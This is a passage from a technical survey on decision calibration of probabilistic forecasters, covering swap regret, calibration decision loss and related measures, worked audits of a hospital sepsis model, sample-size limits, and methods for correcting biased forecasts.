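If the developer knows which forecasts lead a user to which action, the forecaster only has to be unbiased on that user's best-response events. A best-response event is the set of cases in which the forecast makes a particular action the user's best response. The trader has three, one for each place she might trade, and the developer can identify them without knowing her losses. For a doctor who either treats or doesn't, the developer only needs to know the probability threshold for treating.

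*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* gives a bound for forecasters that are only approximately unbiased:

average swap regret ≤ (2L/T) × Σ |total bias on the event for action a|,

with the sum running over the user's actions. L is the most that the utility of any action can change as the probability goes from 0 to 1. The factor of 2 arises because a biased forecast can make the chosen action look better than it is and the alternative look worse.

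The paper also turns the minimax argument into an algorithm. The algorithm tracks the total bias on every event, in both directions, and gives more weight to events where the bias is large. It picks its next forecast at random, with odds chosen so that the weighted bias will barely grow on average, whatever the outcome. After n cases, the bias on an event is at most of order √(n × ln(ET)), where E is the number of events on the list.

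Because E appears only inside a logarithm, adding users has little effect on accuracy. Suppose a developer serves the 731 hospitals that Epic counted, each with its own treatment threshold, which makes 1,462 events. Over 10,000 forecasts, a thousand times as many hospitals would raise the main term of the bound by about 18 percent. The computation grows faster, but still only polynomially. Events can also depend on the patient's chart, so the developer could add "untreated patients over 69" to guard against errors that cancel out between older and younger patients.

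A list of covered users may not protect someone who differs slightly from a user on it. Roth and Shi prove this in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* with an example like the following. Half the time a forecaster says 0.49, and the event always happens. The other half of the time it says 0.51, and the event never happens. A user who acts at 0.49 and above acts every time. The average forecast and the event's frequency are both 0.5, so the forecasts are unbiased for this user. A second user's utilities differ from the first's by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this user's threshold is 0.5. The second user therefore acts only when the event will not happen, and gets the worst possible result every time.

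These forecasts are perverse, and a real model is unlikely to go wrong in exactly this way. The harm from an error in the list depends on how many cases fall between the threshold the developer assumed and the one the user applies. But a developer who asks hospitals for their thresholds and gets rounded answers should also test nearby thresholds.

### Covering every user of a yes-or-no forecast

Kleinberg and colleagues proposed U-calibration in 2023 as a standard for public forecasts, whose users are unknown to the forecaster. Hu and Wu (2024) compare it with their own standard in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. The U-calibration error is the largest external regret that a user could have from trusting the forecasts, across all decision tasks with utilities between 0 and 1. If it is zero, a doctor who follows the forecasts does at least as well as they would by treating everyone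 or treating nobody.

That guarantee is weak. The trader's forecaster has a U-calibration error of zero, even though it put the chance of rain at 25 percent on 50 days and it rained on none of them. Hu and Wu use the same pattern of forecasts to show that an error of zero can mean little.

Its forecasts do not cause swap regret for any user with only two actions either, but they are still biased for many of those users. For example, if a user acts only when the forecast is above 0.5, the forecasts on the other days average 0.25, but the event never happens on those days. Decision calibration for all two-action users is therefore a stricter requirement than no swap regret for all of them. For a yes-or-no event, it is the same as full calibration.

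As with confidence calibration, this holds because users with neighboring thresholds disagree only about the cases between them. If 0.3 and 0.4 are neighboring forecast values, and the total error is zero both above 0.3 and above 0.4, it must also be zero at 0.4. For the lowest value, the same follows from the cases in which a user with a threshold just above it does not act. Every forecast value therefore matches how often the event happens when that value is forecast.

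So exact decision calibration for every two-action user is as strict a requirement as calibration. The two standards differ once we allow small errors. Suppose a forecaster uses the 50 values from 0.26 to 0.75 equally often, and its forecasts are alternately 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low, so the ECE is 0.1. Above any threshold, the errors cancel in pairs, leaving at most one unpaired value. That value accounts for 2 percent of cases, so it adds a bias of at most 0.002 when averaged over all cases. With utilities between 0 and 1, the bound above limits a two-action user's swap regret to 0.008, whereas the bound based on ECE is 0.2.

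Roth and Shi use this gap to protect users they know nothing about. The expected utility of each action is linear in the probability, so the forecasts that make an action the best response always form an interval. A grid of 100 forecast values has only 5,050 intervals, however many different users there are. A forecaster that is nearly unbiased on all of these intervals is nearly unbiased on every user's best-response events. The resulting bound on swap regret is proportional to the number of actions, so it is weak for a user with many actions.

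Hu and Wu removed that dependence. Their measure, the calibration decision loss (CDL), is the largest swap regret that any decision task with utilities between 0 and 1 would suffer by trusting the forecasts. Bairaktari and colleagues describe CDL as actionable because a low value guarantees low swap regret for every user, although estimating it from a finite sample is a separate problem. Hu and Wu prove that

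ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The upper bound follows from the earlier result that no other rule based on the forecast beats best responding by more than twice the ECE. The lower bound comes from the earlier example of a user who has to report a probability and whose loss is the squared error. This user's regret is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, which is at least the square of the average gap.

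Both extremes can occur. If an event always happens and the forecast is always 0.99, CDL is of roughly the same order as the ECE of 0.01, because a user with a threshold between 0.99 and 1 makes the wrong choice every time. If 10,000 forecasts are instead spread evenly over 100 values, each 0.01 too high, the ECE is again 0.01, but CDL is at most 0.0008. A user with a single threshold makes the wrong choice only when the threshold lies between the forecast and the actual frequency, which happens here for at most one of the 100 values.

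Hu and Wu also show that CDL is at least the largest loss of any two-action user and at most twice that loss, because any bounded task is equivalent to a mixture of two-action tasks with different thresholds. Regret here is what the user could have gained by changing the action separately at each forecast value. In the earlier sepsis example, the model gave four equal groups of patients forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, each off by 0.1. The two-action user it harms most has a threshold just above 0.6 and leaves the patients with a forecast of 0.6 untreated, although 70 percent of them have sepsis. This user's average loss over all patients is 0.042 on a 0-to-1 scale, so CDL is between 0.042 and 0.083. From the ECE of 0.10 alone, we could conclude only that CDL is between 0.01 and 0.20.

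The next table shows how fast a forecaster of a yes-or-no event can reduce each measure against an adversary. T is the number of forecasts, k is the number of actions available to the user, and every figure is an average per forecast, without constant factors.

| Measure | Who is protected, and against what | Best known guarantee | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-calibration error | Every user, against any fixed action | 1/√T | 1/√T |
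| Swap regret (Roth and Shi) | Every user with k actions, against swaps | k × √(log T / T) | 1/√T |
| CDL | Every user, against swaps | log T / √T | 1/√T |
| ECE | Every user, against swaps | Slightly better than T^(−1/3) | About T^(−0.46) |

The limit of 1/√T comes from chance, since even fair coin flips produce regret of that order. For ECE, Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no forecaster can do better than about T^(−0.472), and Dagan and colleagues have since raised that limit and slightly improved on Foster and Vohra's guarantee. Hu and Wu's method reduces CDL faster than any method can reduce ECE. A developer who aims for low ECE is therefore pursuing a harder goal than protecting users requires. These rates describe very long records, though, and without the constants a hospital with 5,000 patients cannot use them to decide which method would serve it better.

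### More than two outcomes

Covering everyone becomes much harder when the forecast is a list of probabilities, such as one for each of ten skin diseases. Foster and Vohra's method for full calibration has an average error of about T^(−1/(d+2)) after T forecasts with d + 1 possible outcomes. If we ignore constants, reducing the error to 0.1 for ten diseases would take 10^11 forecasts. Rivkin and colleagues report that a 2025 algorithm by Peng handles many outcomes better, but the number of forecasts required grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

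Protection against swap regret takes far less data. With three outcomes, two probabilities determine the third, so each forecast is a point in a plane and each action is the best response within a polygon. Roth and Shi required low bias on every convex polygon that the grid allows. There are so many of these polygons that their algorithm's running time was exponential, and average regret fell only as k × T^(−3/8). Rivkin and colleagues instead divide the polygons into triangles. The regions for k actions divide into a number of triangles proportional to k, and there are few enough possible triangles to check them all. Average regret then falls as √(k × log T / T). Up to the logarithm, this matches what a user could achieve with a purpose-built algorithm given the user's utilities.

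For any larger number of outcomes, Rivkin and colleagues prove a bound of about d × √(k × log T / T), provided the forecaster knows the maximum number of actions available to any user. For ten diseases and two treatments, again ignoring constants, about 200,000 forecasts would bring the regret below 0.1. However, their algorithm has to consider roughly T^(kd²) ways of dividing the forecasts among actions, which here is T^162, far too many for any computer.

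The dependence on the number of actions is also probably unavoidable. Hu and Wu could ignore it because they dealt with yes-or-no events. Rivkin and colleagues show that ignoring it with more outcomes, at a comparable rate, would require a breakthrough on ECE. A developer who can name the users avoids both problems, because the algorithm for a fixed list runs in polynomial time and tracks only 1,462 events for the 731 hospitals.

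### Comparing users with other ways of deciding

The rules we have compared users with so far depend only on the user's actions or on the forecast. But a nurse may have a rule based on facts about the patient, such as treating everyone with a fever who is over 69, and a hospital would want to know whether its doctors would do better to follow it. Omniprediction covers this comparison. An omnipredictor is a single forecaster whose users, whatever their losses, do at least about as well by best responding to its forecasts as by following any rule in a chosen benchmark class.

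*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* gets such a guarantee by combining two conditions. Decision calibration makes the predicted loss from the doctors' own actions accurate on average. Decision cross-calibration does the same for the actions that the benchmark rules recommend. Since the doctors choose the action with the lowest predicted loss for every patient, and the predictions are right on average for both sets of actions, the nurse's rule cannot have had a lower loss.

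A forecaster that gives every patient the base rate can fail the second condition. If the nurse is good at picking out the patients with sepsis, the base rate makes her rule look worse than it is. Omniprediction therefore tests for some of the knowledge that calibration does not test for, but only as much as the benchmark rules reflect.

### Which users to choose

A developer can know its users' actions when software applies the thresholds. Wisconsin's school authorities sort pupils into three risk categories, and the developer can read the boundaries between them. A hospital that sets an alert threshold for a sepsis model has recorded the forecast at which it wants a doctor to respond, although individual doctors may not follow the alert. But a weather service can't ask everyone who checks the forecast what threshold they use, and a language model's users may want a probability for a decision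 that its developer didn't anticipate. Even one doctor's threshold can change from patient to patient.

For a yes-or-no event, the developer of a new forecaster has little reason to cover only a list of decision-makers. Over 10,000 forecasts, requiring low bias on all 5,050 intervals, rather than on the 1,462 events for the 731 hospitals, raises the main term of the bound on each event's bias by only about 4 percent. The developer then doesn't have to worry about rounded thresholds or hospitals that sign up later. With many outcomes, covering everyone takes so much computation that a list is the realistic choice, and the developer should publish it so that anyone left off knows they are not covered.

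CDL can be too strict for auditing an existing model, however, because it reflects the worst-affected user, who may not exist. In the four-group model, that user would withhold treatment from a patient with a 60 percent chance of sepsis, which no hospital is likely to do. Rejecting the model for that reason would deprive the doctor with a threshold of 0.4 of forecasts that are decision calibrated for her. If the auditor knows the hospital's threshold, it makes more sense to test the model at that threshold and nearby ones, and to use CDL when the users are unknown. If the model fails at those thresholds, fixing it is a separate task, because its developer may have to adjust existing forecasts.

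## Measuring decision calibration from records

### The audit for a known user

An auditor who knows the user's utilities can check decision calibration with only a log of forecasts and outcomes. Suppose a hospital has records of 5,000 patients, with one forecast each, and its doctors lose 4 for treating a patient and 10 for missing a case of sepsis, as before. The audit has six steps.

1. Fix the utilities before looking at any outcomes. Here they give a treatment threshold of 0.4.
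2. Work out the best response to each logged forecast. The audit uses the action the forecast recommends, even if the doctor did something else.
3. Group the patients by recommended action.
4. In each group, subtract the frequency of sepsis from the average forecast. The difference is the bias.
5. Attach an interval. For n patients with frequency q, a 95 percent interval is roughly ±1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n).
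6. Convert the bias into lost utility.

| Recommended action | Patients | Average forecast | Patients with sepsis | Frequency | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave untreated | 4,600 | 0.08 | 460 | 0.10 | −0.02 ± 0.009 |
| Treat | 400 | 0.60 | 228 | 0.57 | +0.03 ± 0.049 |

The forecasts in the first row are too low, and chance is unlikely to explain this. The second row is inconclusive, because the true bias could be anything from about −0.02 to +0.08.

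For step 6, the auditor multiplies each bias by the number of patients and by the extra loss when the event happens, which is 10 for an untreated patient and 0 for a treated one. The forecasts implied a total loss of 5,280. The actual loss was 6,200, which is 920 higher, with an interval from about 520 to 1,320. But no swap of actions would have helped. Even allowing for sampling error, the frequency is well below 0.4 in the first group and well above it in the second. The hospital should therefore budget for more missed cases and keep its threshold. (This takes the outcomes at face value, which is a mistake if treatment prevents sepsis.)

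The interval also assumes the cases are independent. Epic's model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and a hundred scores for one patient share a single outcome. An auditor who counted them as a hundred cases would get an interval about ten times too narrow.

Grouping by action can hide errors that cancel within a group. Foster and Hart's stronger notion of regret, which Hu and Wu call the calibration fixed decision loss, would reveal those that reduce the user's utility. But an auditor can estimate it directly only if each forecast value has many cases. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (2026) describes a compromise called utility calibration, which compares predicted with actual utility within ranges of predicted utility. For untreated patients, predicted utility falls as the forecast rises, so the auditor would check ranges of forecasts. If the ranges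 were narrow enough, this would expose the errors of the earlier model that forecast 0.2 for the sicker patients and 0.3 for the healthier ones.

### How many cases the audit needs

Turning the interval formula around gives the number of cases needed for an interval of ±w:

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q)/w².

At an event rate of 0.1, an auditor needs about 864 cases for each action to get an interval of ±0.02. If the model recommends an action in only 2 percent of cases, collecting 864 of them takes about 43,200 logged forecasts. Halving the width of the interval would quadruple both numbers.

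A hospital with 5,000 forecasts would have only 100 cases of that action, which gives an interval of ±0.059. Whether that is narrow enough depends on whom the audit is meant to protect. Those 100 patients are 2 percent of the total, so uncertainty about their bias adds only about ±0.0012 to the average bias over all patients. The hospital can predict its total losses quite accurately without knowing whether the model is safe for those 100 patients.

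Checking every forecast value takes much more data than checking the average for each action. *The Verification Tax* (2026) studies this problem for classifiers that are rarely wrong. With n test items and an error rate of ε, the smallest difference in calibration that an auditor can detect between two models is (Lε/n)^(1/3), where L limits how quickly the gap between forecast and frequency can change between forecast values. If L is 1, the error rate is 1 percent and there are 10,000 items, that difference is 0.01, as large as the error rate. An auditor could estimate the average bias to within about 0.002 from the same 10,000 items.

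### Why a sample cannot reveal CDL

An auditor who doesn't know the users can't group the forecasts by the actions users take. CDL, the largest swap regret for any user with utilities between 0 and 1, would cover all of them, but the auditor has to estimate it from a sample. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) named the two properties that the auditor wants in a measure. It should be actionable, which means that it bounds what users lose by trusting the forecasts, and testable, which means that we can estimate it accurately from a finite sample.

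Bairaktari and colleagues show how the two conflict, using a forecaster that is perfectly calibrated by construction. Each forecast p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, and the event then happens with probability p. As in the earlier squared-error task, a user reports a number a, here with utility 1 − (a − y)². Reporting p has zero true swap regret.

In a sample of T cases, though, every forecast is different. A swap rule can therefore give each case its own replacement, and the best replacement for each report is the outcome itself, 0 or 1. The sample swap regret is then the average of (p − y)². Every forecast is at least 1/3 away from both 0 and 1, so each term is at least 1/9. The sample CDL is therefore at least 1/9 whether the auditor has a hundred cases or a billion. (The average of (p − y)² is in fact about 0.24.)

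The example proves that no measure can meet both of these requirements:

- For every distribution of forecasts and outcomes, and every task with utilities between 0 and 1, the measure is at least the swap regret of a user who best responds.
- When the forecaster is calibrated, the measure's average value on a sample approaches zero as the sample grows.

A sample is itself a distribution, so the first requirement means the measure must be at least 1/9 on every sample in the example. That violates the second requirement.

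This result concerns measures that the auditor computes directly on the sample. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if any method learns a forecaster from n cases and guarantees a low ECE whatever the data, its forecasts must nearly always take one of at most n² values, unless chance plays almost no part in the outcomes. Logistic regression and other models whose forecasts vary continuously therefore cannot carry such a guarantee.

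Rounding the forecasts makes ECE measurable, but chance can still make the estimate too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster uses every whole percentage from 0 to 100 equally often. With 5,000 cases, each value has about 50, and chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.04. An auditor can estimate how much of a result is due to chance by repeatedly simulating outcomes, using the forecasts as probabilities, and calculating the ECE each time.

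A measure can also be testable without being actionable. One example is the distance from calibration, which is the average amount by which the forecasts differ from those of the nearest calibrated forecaster. Hartline and colleagues give a more extreme version of the earlier example that used forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. In their version, the forecast is 49.99 percent on half of the days and 50.01 percent on the other half. It always rains on the 49.99 percent days and never on the 50.01 percent days. A calibrated forecaster would say 50 percent every day, so the distance is only 0.0001, but someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50 percent is wrong every day.

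### Limiting the corrections

Rossellini and colleagues get around the conflict by comparing the user with fewer alternatives. Their cutoff calibration error is the largest bias on any interval of forecasts, weighted by the interval's share of cases:

max over intervals I of |E[(y − p) × 1(p is in I)]|,

where 1(p is in I) equals 1 for forecasts in the interval and 0 for the rest. In the earlier four-group sepsis model, where the errors alternate in sign, it is 0.025, compared with an ECE of 0.10.

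The guarantee covers users who choose between two actions and lose τ from one mistake and 1 − τ from the other, where τ is the user's threshold. If such a user best responds to the forecasts, their loss exceeds their loss under the best monotone correction by at most twice the cutoff error. A monotone correction never reverses the order of two forecasts, so it amounts to moving the threshold. Rossellini and colleagues argue that this is the sensible comparison, since no one would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent.

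The estimate's sampling guarantee holds for any data, but it is very loose. With 95 percent confidence, the estimate is within about 22.4/√n of the true value, where n is the number of cases. That is ±0.32 for 5,000 cases, and guaranteeing ±0.02 would take about 1.26 million. The estimate was much more precise in simulations by Bairaktari and colleagues, where its standard deviation with 1,000 cases was between 0.012 and 0.016.

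Monotone corrections miss forecasts in the wrong order, like those of the model that gave its sicker patients the lower number. Bairaktari and colleagues object that these corrections detect only forecasts that are generally too high or too low, and miss problems such as overconfidence. That example seems wrong, because pulling extreme forecasts toward the middle fixes overconfidence and is a monotone correction.

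*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) identifies which families of corrections an auditor can test. Each correction, combined with a threshold, defines a set of forecasts at which the user acts. How much data the auditor needs depends on the VC dimension d of these sets, which is the largest number of forecasts that they can split into "act" and "don't act" in every possible way. On the order of d/ε² cases, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the loss to within ε, and every method needs at least about √d cases.

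With monotone corrections, the user acts at every forecast above some cutoff. No cutoff can make the user act at a lower forecast but not at a higher one, so the dimension is 1. But no finite sample is enough to test all corrections that change smoothly with the forecast. A smooth correction can rise just above the threshold and fall just below it any number of times, so the sets of forecasts at which the user acts can split any number of points in every way.

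Gopalan and colleagues give efficient tests for corrections that fall between these cases, where the user acts on at most r separate intervals. The umbrella rule that Rossellini and colleagues dismiss uses a single interval, as does treating patients with a forecast of 0.2 but not 0.3, which would have saved the doctor 50 in the earlier example. The dimension for one interval is only 2, so an auditor who suspects that a model ranks some patients in the wrong order can test for that without much more data.

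### Changing how users respond

The impossibility result applies to users who best respond to the exact forecast. If users round the forecast first, many cases share each rounded value, and the auditor can estimate a frequency for each. To compute binned ECE, the auditor rounds forecasts down to multiples of 1/m and calculates the ECE of the rounded forecasts. Twice this value bounds the swap regret of every user who rounds the same way before choosing an action. Rounding adds an error of about 1/m, and sampling T cases adds about √(m/T). These errors balance when m is about T^(1/3), or about 17 bins for 5,000 cases. The total error is then of order T^(−1/3).

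Adding random noise to the forecast has a similar effect. In the umbrella example, noise of a few percentage points would make forecasts of 50.01 and 49.99 percent almost impossible to tell apart, and it rains on half of those days taken together. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for a forecaster at distance ε from calibration, suitable noise reduces both ECE and CDL to order √ε. Noise of size σ adds an error of about σ and leaves a bias of about ε/σ, so the best choice is σ = √ε. They also prove that no other method that processes forecasts one at a time achieves a better order. Smooth ECE, which adds noise before calculating ECE, has the same sampling error as binned ECE.

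Soft-binned CDL (SCDL), introduced by Bairaktari and colleagues in May 2026, uses rounding in a way that takes less data in the long run. For a grid of multiples of 1/m, the auditor randomly rounds each forecast up or down to a neighboring grid point, with odds that keep its average unchanged. A forecast of 0.3 on a grid of quarters becomes 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2. Let π_j be the share of cases that land on j/m, q_j the frequency of the event among them, and (x)₊ the larger of x and 0. Then

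SCDL_m = max over i of [ Σ_{j ≤ i} π_j (q_j − (i + 1)/m)₊ + Σ_{j > i} π_j (i/m − q_j)₊ ].

Each i stands for a user whose threshold lies between i/m and (i + 1)/m. The first sum counts cases where this user does not act although the event is frequent enough to justify it, and the second counts the opposite mistake. The formula measures the first mistake from the top of that range and the second from the bottom, so it ignores errors that rounding could have caused.

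As m doubles, the finer grid reveals more error, so SCDL_m rises, while the rounding error 1/m falls. SCDL is the smallest result from taking the larger of these two values at each m = 2, 4, 8 and so on. The next table shows the calculation for the four-group sepsis model, treating its frequencies as exact.

| m | SCDL_m | 1/m | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
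| 32 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 64 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 128 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.023 |

The SCDL is 0.020, at m = 64. Users should then round each forecast to a multiple of 1/64 by the same random method and best respond to the result. Their swap regret is at most 2 × SCDL + 2/m, or about 0.07 here, and never exceeds four times the SCDL.

A hospital might dislike this rule because it makes some treatment decisions random. A doctor with a threshold of 0.4 who sees a forecast of 0.395 would round it up to 0.406 with probability 0.28 and down to 0.391 otherwise, and so would treat about one in four such patients, chosen at random. Bairaktari and colleagues note that always rounding down preserves the guarantees. However, a tiny change in the forecasts can then make the measure jump.

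The next table compares the measures. The last column ignores constant factors.

| Measure | Protects against | What users must do | Sampling error after T cases | At T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | Every swap | Best respond | Does not shrink | – |
| Cutoff calibration error | Monotone corrections | Best respond | T^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | Every swap | Add noise | T^(−1/4) | 0.10 |
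| Binned ECE | Every swap | Round | T^(−1/3) | 0.05 |
| Smooth ECE | Every swap | Add noise | T^(−1/3) | 0.05 |
| SCDL | Every swap | Round | log T / √T | 0.09 |

(Smooth calibration error is a testable measure that is always within a factor of two of the distance from calibration.)

Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure protecting against every swap can have a sampling error below order 1/√T, so SCDL's error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. But that factor matters for records of realistic size because, if we ignore constants, SCDL's error bound falls below binned ECE's only after about 24 million cases.

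Their experiments give some idea of how the measures behave on smaller samples. They fitted a logistic regression to 500 simulated cases, varying how badly the model suited the data, and then estimated each measure from 1,000 cases. SCDL had the smallest standard deviation in three of the four settings. In the second setting, for example, it was 0.006, compared with 0.015 for binned ECE and 0.016 for the cutoff error. But SCDL's values are also smaller, and relative to its average, SCDL varied least in only one setting.

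In a second experiment, SCDL, ECE and the cutoff error all closely tracked the swap regret of a user with a threshold of 0.35. When the researchers reversed the model by replacing each forecast p with 1 − p, ECE still tracked regret closely and SCDL tracked it moderately well, but the cutoff error no longer tracked it. The reversed model shows what monotone corrections miss, but an auditor would notice it from a simple plot of frequency against forecast. For most hospitals, the cutoff error seems the better choice when users are unknown, because it doesn't require doctors to round anything. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, as testable and actionable.

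### Losses that are not linear in the outcome

These measures apply to yes-or-no events, for which the expected loss is always linear in the probability. Other forecasts are of quantities, such as how many patients will need a bed tomorrow. A ward loses little if it is nearly full and a great deal if it overflows, so the average number of patients is not enough to calculate its expected loss.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, handle nonlinear losses in a standard way. They describe the outcome by m features, such as the number of patients, its square, and whether it exceeds the number of beds, so that the loss is linear in the features. The forecaster then predicts the average of each feature. Some families of losses need a very large or even infinite number of features, and Tang and colleagues prove that verifying decision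 calibration for users who exactly best respond takes a sample of at least order √m.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose a forecaster uses m different forecasts equally often, and every forecast misses its outcome by the same distance, in one of two directions. If the direction is random each time, the forecaster is calibrated. If each forecast always misses in its own fixed direction, the forecaster fails for some user whose best response differs between forecasts that miss one way and forecasts that miss the other. An auditor can distinguish the two situations only by seeing the same forecast at least twice, which takes about √m cases.

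Smoothing the user's response avoids this limit. The user takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × predicted loss), rather than always taking the action with the lowest predicted loss. Economists call this a quantal response, and a large β makes it close to the best response. Tang and colleagues prove a sufficient sample size that does not depend on m but grows as k²β⁴/ε², where k is the number of actions and ε is the permitted error.

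This bound is too large to be of much use to a hospital. Smoothing can raise the user's predicted loss by up to (log k + 1)/β. Keeping that increase below 0.05 with two actions requires a β of about 34. If ε is also 0.05, the bound is about 2 billion cases, ignoring constants. A hospital that knows its own loss can do better by having the model predict that loss for each action, then comparing the average prediction with the average actual loss.

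### How failures look in the records

Rare actions produce wide confidence intervals, and an auditor should report such a result as inconclusive instead of as a pass. A low overall cutoff error doesn't rule out a large bias in the forecasts that lead to a rare action. Rossellini and colleagues point out that the bias within a range of forecasts is at most the cutoff error divided by that range's share of cases. A cutoff error of only 0.005 therefore allows a bias as large as 0.25 among the 2 percent of patients for whom the model recommends a rare treatment.

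Testing nearby thresholds matters most when many forecasts lie within a percentage point or two of the user's threshold, which the auditor can check by counting them. If the biases change sharply from one threshold to the next, the hospital shouldn't rely on a pass at exactly 0.4.

Missing outcomes can matter more than sampling error. Suppose the hospital in the first example never learned what happened to 300 of the 4,600 untreated patients and recorded them as free of sepsis. The frequency is 0.10 if none of them had sepsis and 0.165 if all of them did. The bias could be anywhere from −0.02 to −0.085, a much wider range than the sampling interval of ±0.009. Dropping the 300 patients would give 0.107, but this is right only if they were as likely to have sepsis as the other untreated patients. An auditor should report the full range unless there is evidence about the missing patients.

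A similar problem arises when some outcomes are known sooner than others. A school learns that a pupil has dropped out as soon as it happens, but can't confirm that a pupil has graduated on time until the scheduled graduation date. Recent forecasts with known outcomes will therefore include too many dropouts, making the model's predicted chances of graduation look too high. The auditor should include only year groups that have reached their graduation date, when every pupil's outcome is known.

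An overall average can conceal drift. If the average forecast for untreated patients is 0.08 all year, but the frequency is 0.04 in the first half and 0.12 in the second, the bias for the year is zero when both halves have the same number of patients. The hospital would pass a model whose forecasts are now too low by 0.04. To find drift, the auditor can sort the cases by date and plot the running total of y − p for each action. For an unbiased model, the line fluctuates around zero. A steady slope indicates a bias, and the point where the slope starts shows roughly when the bias began. The sampling guarantees for the cutoff error and SCDL assume that all cases come from the same distribution, so they do not hold for records with drift.

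An auditor cannot tell from the records alone whether someone chose the utilities after seeing the outcomes. The four-group model passes at a threshold of 0.4 and fails at 0.25, so a vendor with access to the outcomes could report only the first result. An honest auditor who tries many thresholds risks false alarms. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, ten independent tests at the 95 percent level have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. A record of the utilities dated before the outcomes prevents the vendor from choosing them to get a pass. If no such record exists, the auditor can use the cutoff error, which covers every threshold at once.

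## Correcting a forecaster that fails

If a model fails the audit, its developer can retrain it or correct its forecasts. Correction is cheaper and needs only forecasts and outcomes from past cases, so it also works on a model that the developer has bought and can't look inside. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* describes a correction method that shifts all the forecasts leading to the same action by the same amount, checks the result, and repeats.

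### A correction by hand

Suppose the doctor with a threshold of 0.4 uses a model with the following results for 400 patients, 100 at each forecast.

| Forecast | Frequency | Action | Forecast after round 1 | Action | Forecast after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | Don't treat | 0.20 | Don't treat | 0.15 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | Don't treat | 0.45 | Treat | 0.467 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | Treat | 0.55 | Treat | 0.567 |
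| 0.80 | 0.75 | Treat | 0.75 | Treat | 0.767 |

The untreated patients have an average forecast of 0.225 and a frequency of 0.325, so the developer adds 0.10 to both of their forecasts. The treated patients have an average forecast of 0.70 and a frequency of 0.65, so the developer subtracts 0.05 from theirs.

The forecast of 0.35 is now 0.45, which is above the threshold, so the doctor will treat those patients. This changes both groups, and the developer has to check them again. The patients who remain untreated have a forecast of 0.20 and a frequency of 0.15, so their forecast comes down by 0.05. The treated patients now average 0.583 against a frequency of 0.60, so their forecasts go up by 0.017. No forecast crosses 0.4 this time, and the averages match for both actions. (Round 2 also moved two forecasts that round 1 had made exactly right, because the method looks only at averages.)

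The original forecasts implied a total loss of 1,250, but the doctor's actual loss was 1,450. After the correction, the implied and actual losses are both 1,350, so the doctor loses 100 less than before.

All of that 100 comes from the patients whose treatment changed. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) calculate the avoidable loss per patient when a forecast leads to the wrong action as the distance between the frequency and the threshold, multiplied by a constant that depends on the utilities. For this doctor the constant is 10, so the loss is 10 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 1 per patient. If no forecast had crossed the threshold, the correction would have improved the estimate of the doctor's loss without changing the loss itself.

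### Why the rounds come to an end

Let d be the frequency minus the average forecast in one group. Adding d to every forecast in the group lowers its mean squared error by exactly d²:

E[(y − p − d)²] = E[(y − p)²] − 2d × E[y − p] + d² = E[(y − p)²] − d².

The Brier score over all patients falls by the average of d², weighted by group size. In round 1 the fall is 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00625, which takes the score from 0.2106 to 0.2044. Round 2 lowers it to 0.2035. If a shift would push a forecast below 0 or above 1, the developer sets the forecast to 0 or 1 instead, which can only reduce the squared error further.

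The developer repeats the correction until the average size of the shifts is below some tolerance ε. Until then, each round lowers the squared error by at least ε², because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. For a yes-or-no event, the squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so the process takes at most 1/ε² rounds, or 400 for a tolerance of 0.05. Zhao and colleagues prove a looser bound of K/ε², where K is the number of actions.

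With only one user, there is only one way to group the forecasts. To cover every user who chooses among K actions, the developer has to begin each round by searching for the division of forecasts into actions that has the largest total bias. For a yes-or-no event with two actions, the developer can try every threshold. With many possible outcomes the search is much harder, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general. Zhao and colleagues make the boundaries between actions gradual instead of sharp so they can search by gradient descent. Gradient descent may miss the division with the most bias, so a search that finds no bias is some evidence that none exists but doesn't prove it.

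### The 2021 image experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven diagnostic categories. They trained a neural network to about 90 percent accuracy, corrected it using about 15 percent of the images, and tested it on another 10 percent. To represent users, they generated 500 random loss functions with three actions each, drawing every loss from a normal distribution.

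They compared the method with two others. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, which makes all the forecasts more or less extreme. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible and adjusts each class's probability using the probabilities of all the classes. They always applied temperature scaling first, so the results show what the other methods add to it.

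The gap between predicted and actual loss shrank with more rounds, both on average and for the worst of the 500 loss functions. It shrank more than with Dirichlet calibration. The loss from the decisions themselves fell only slightly. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percent and squared error fell by 0.010.

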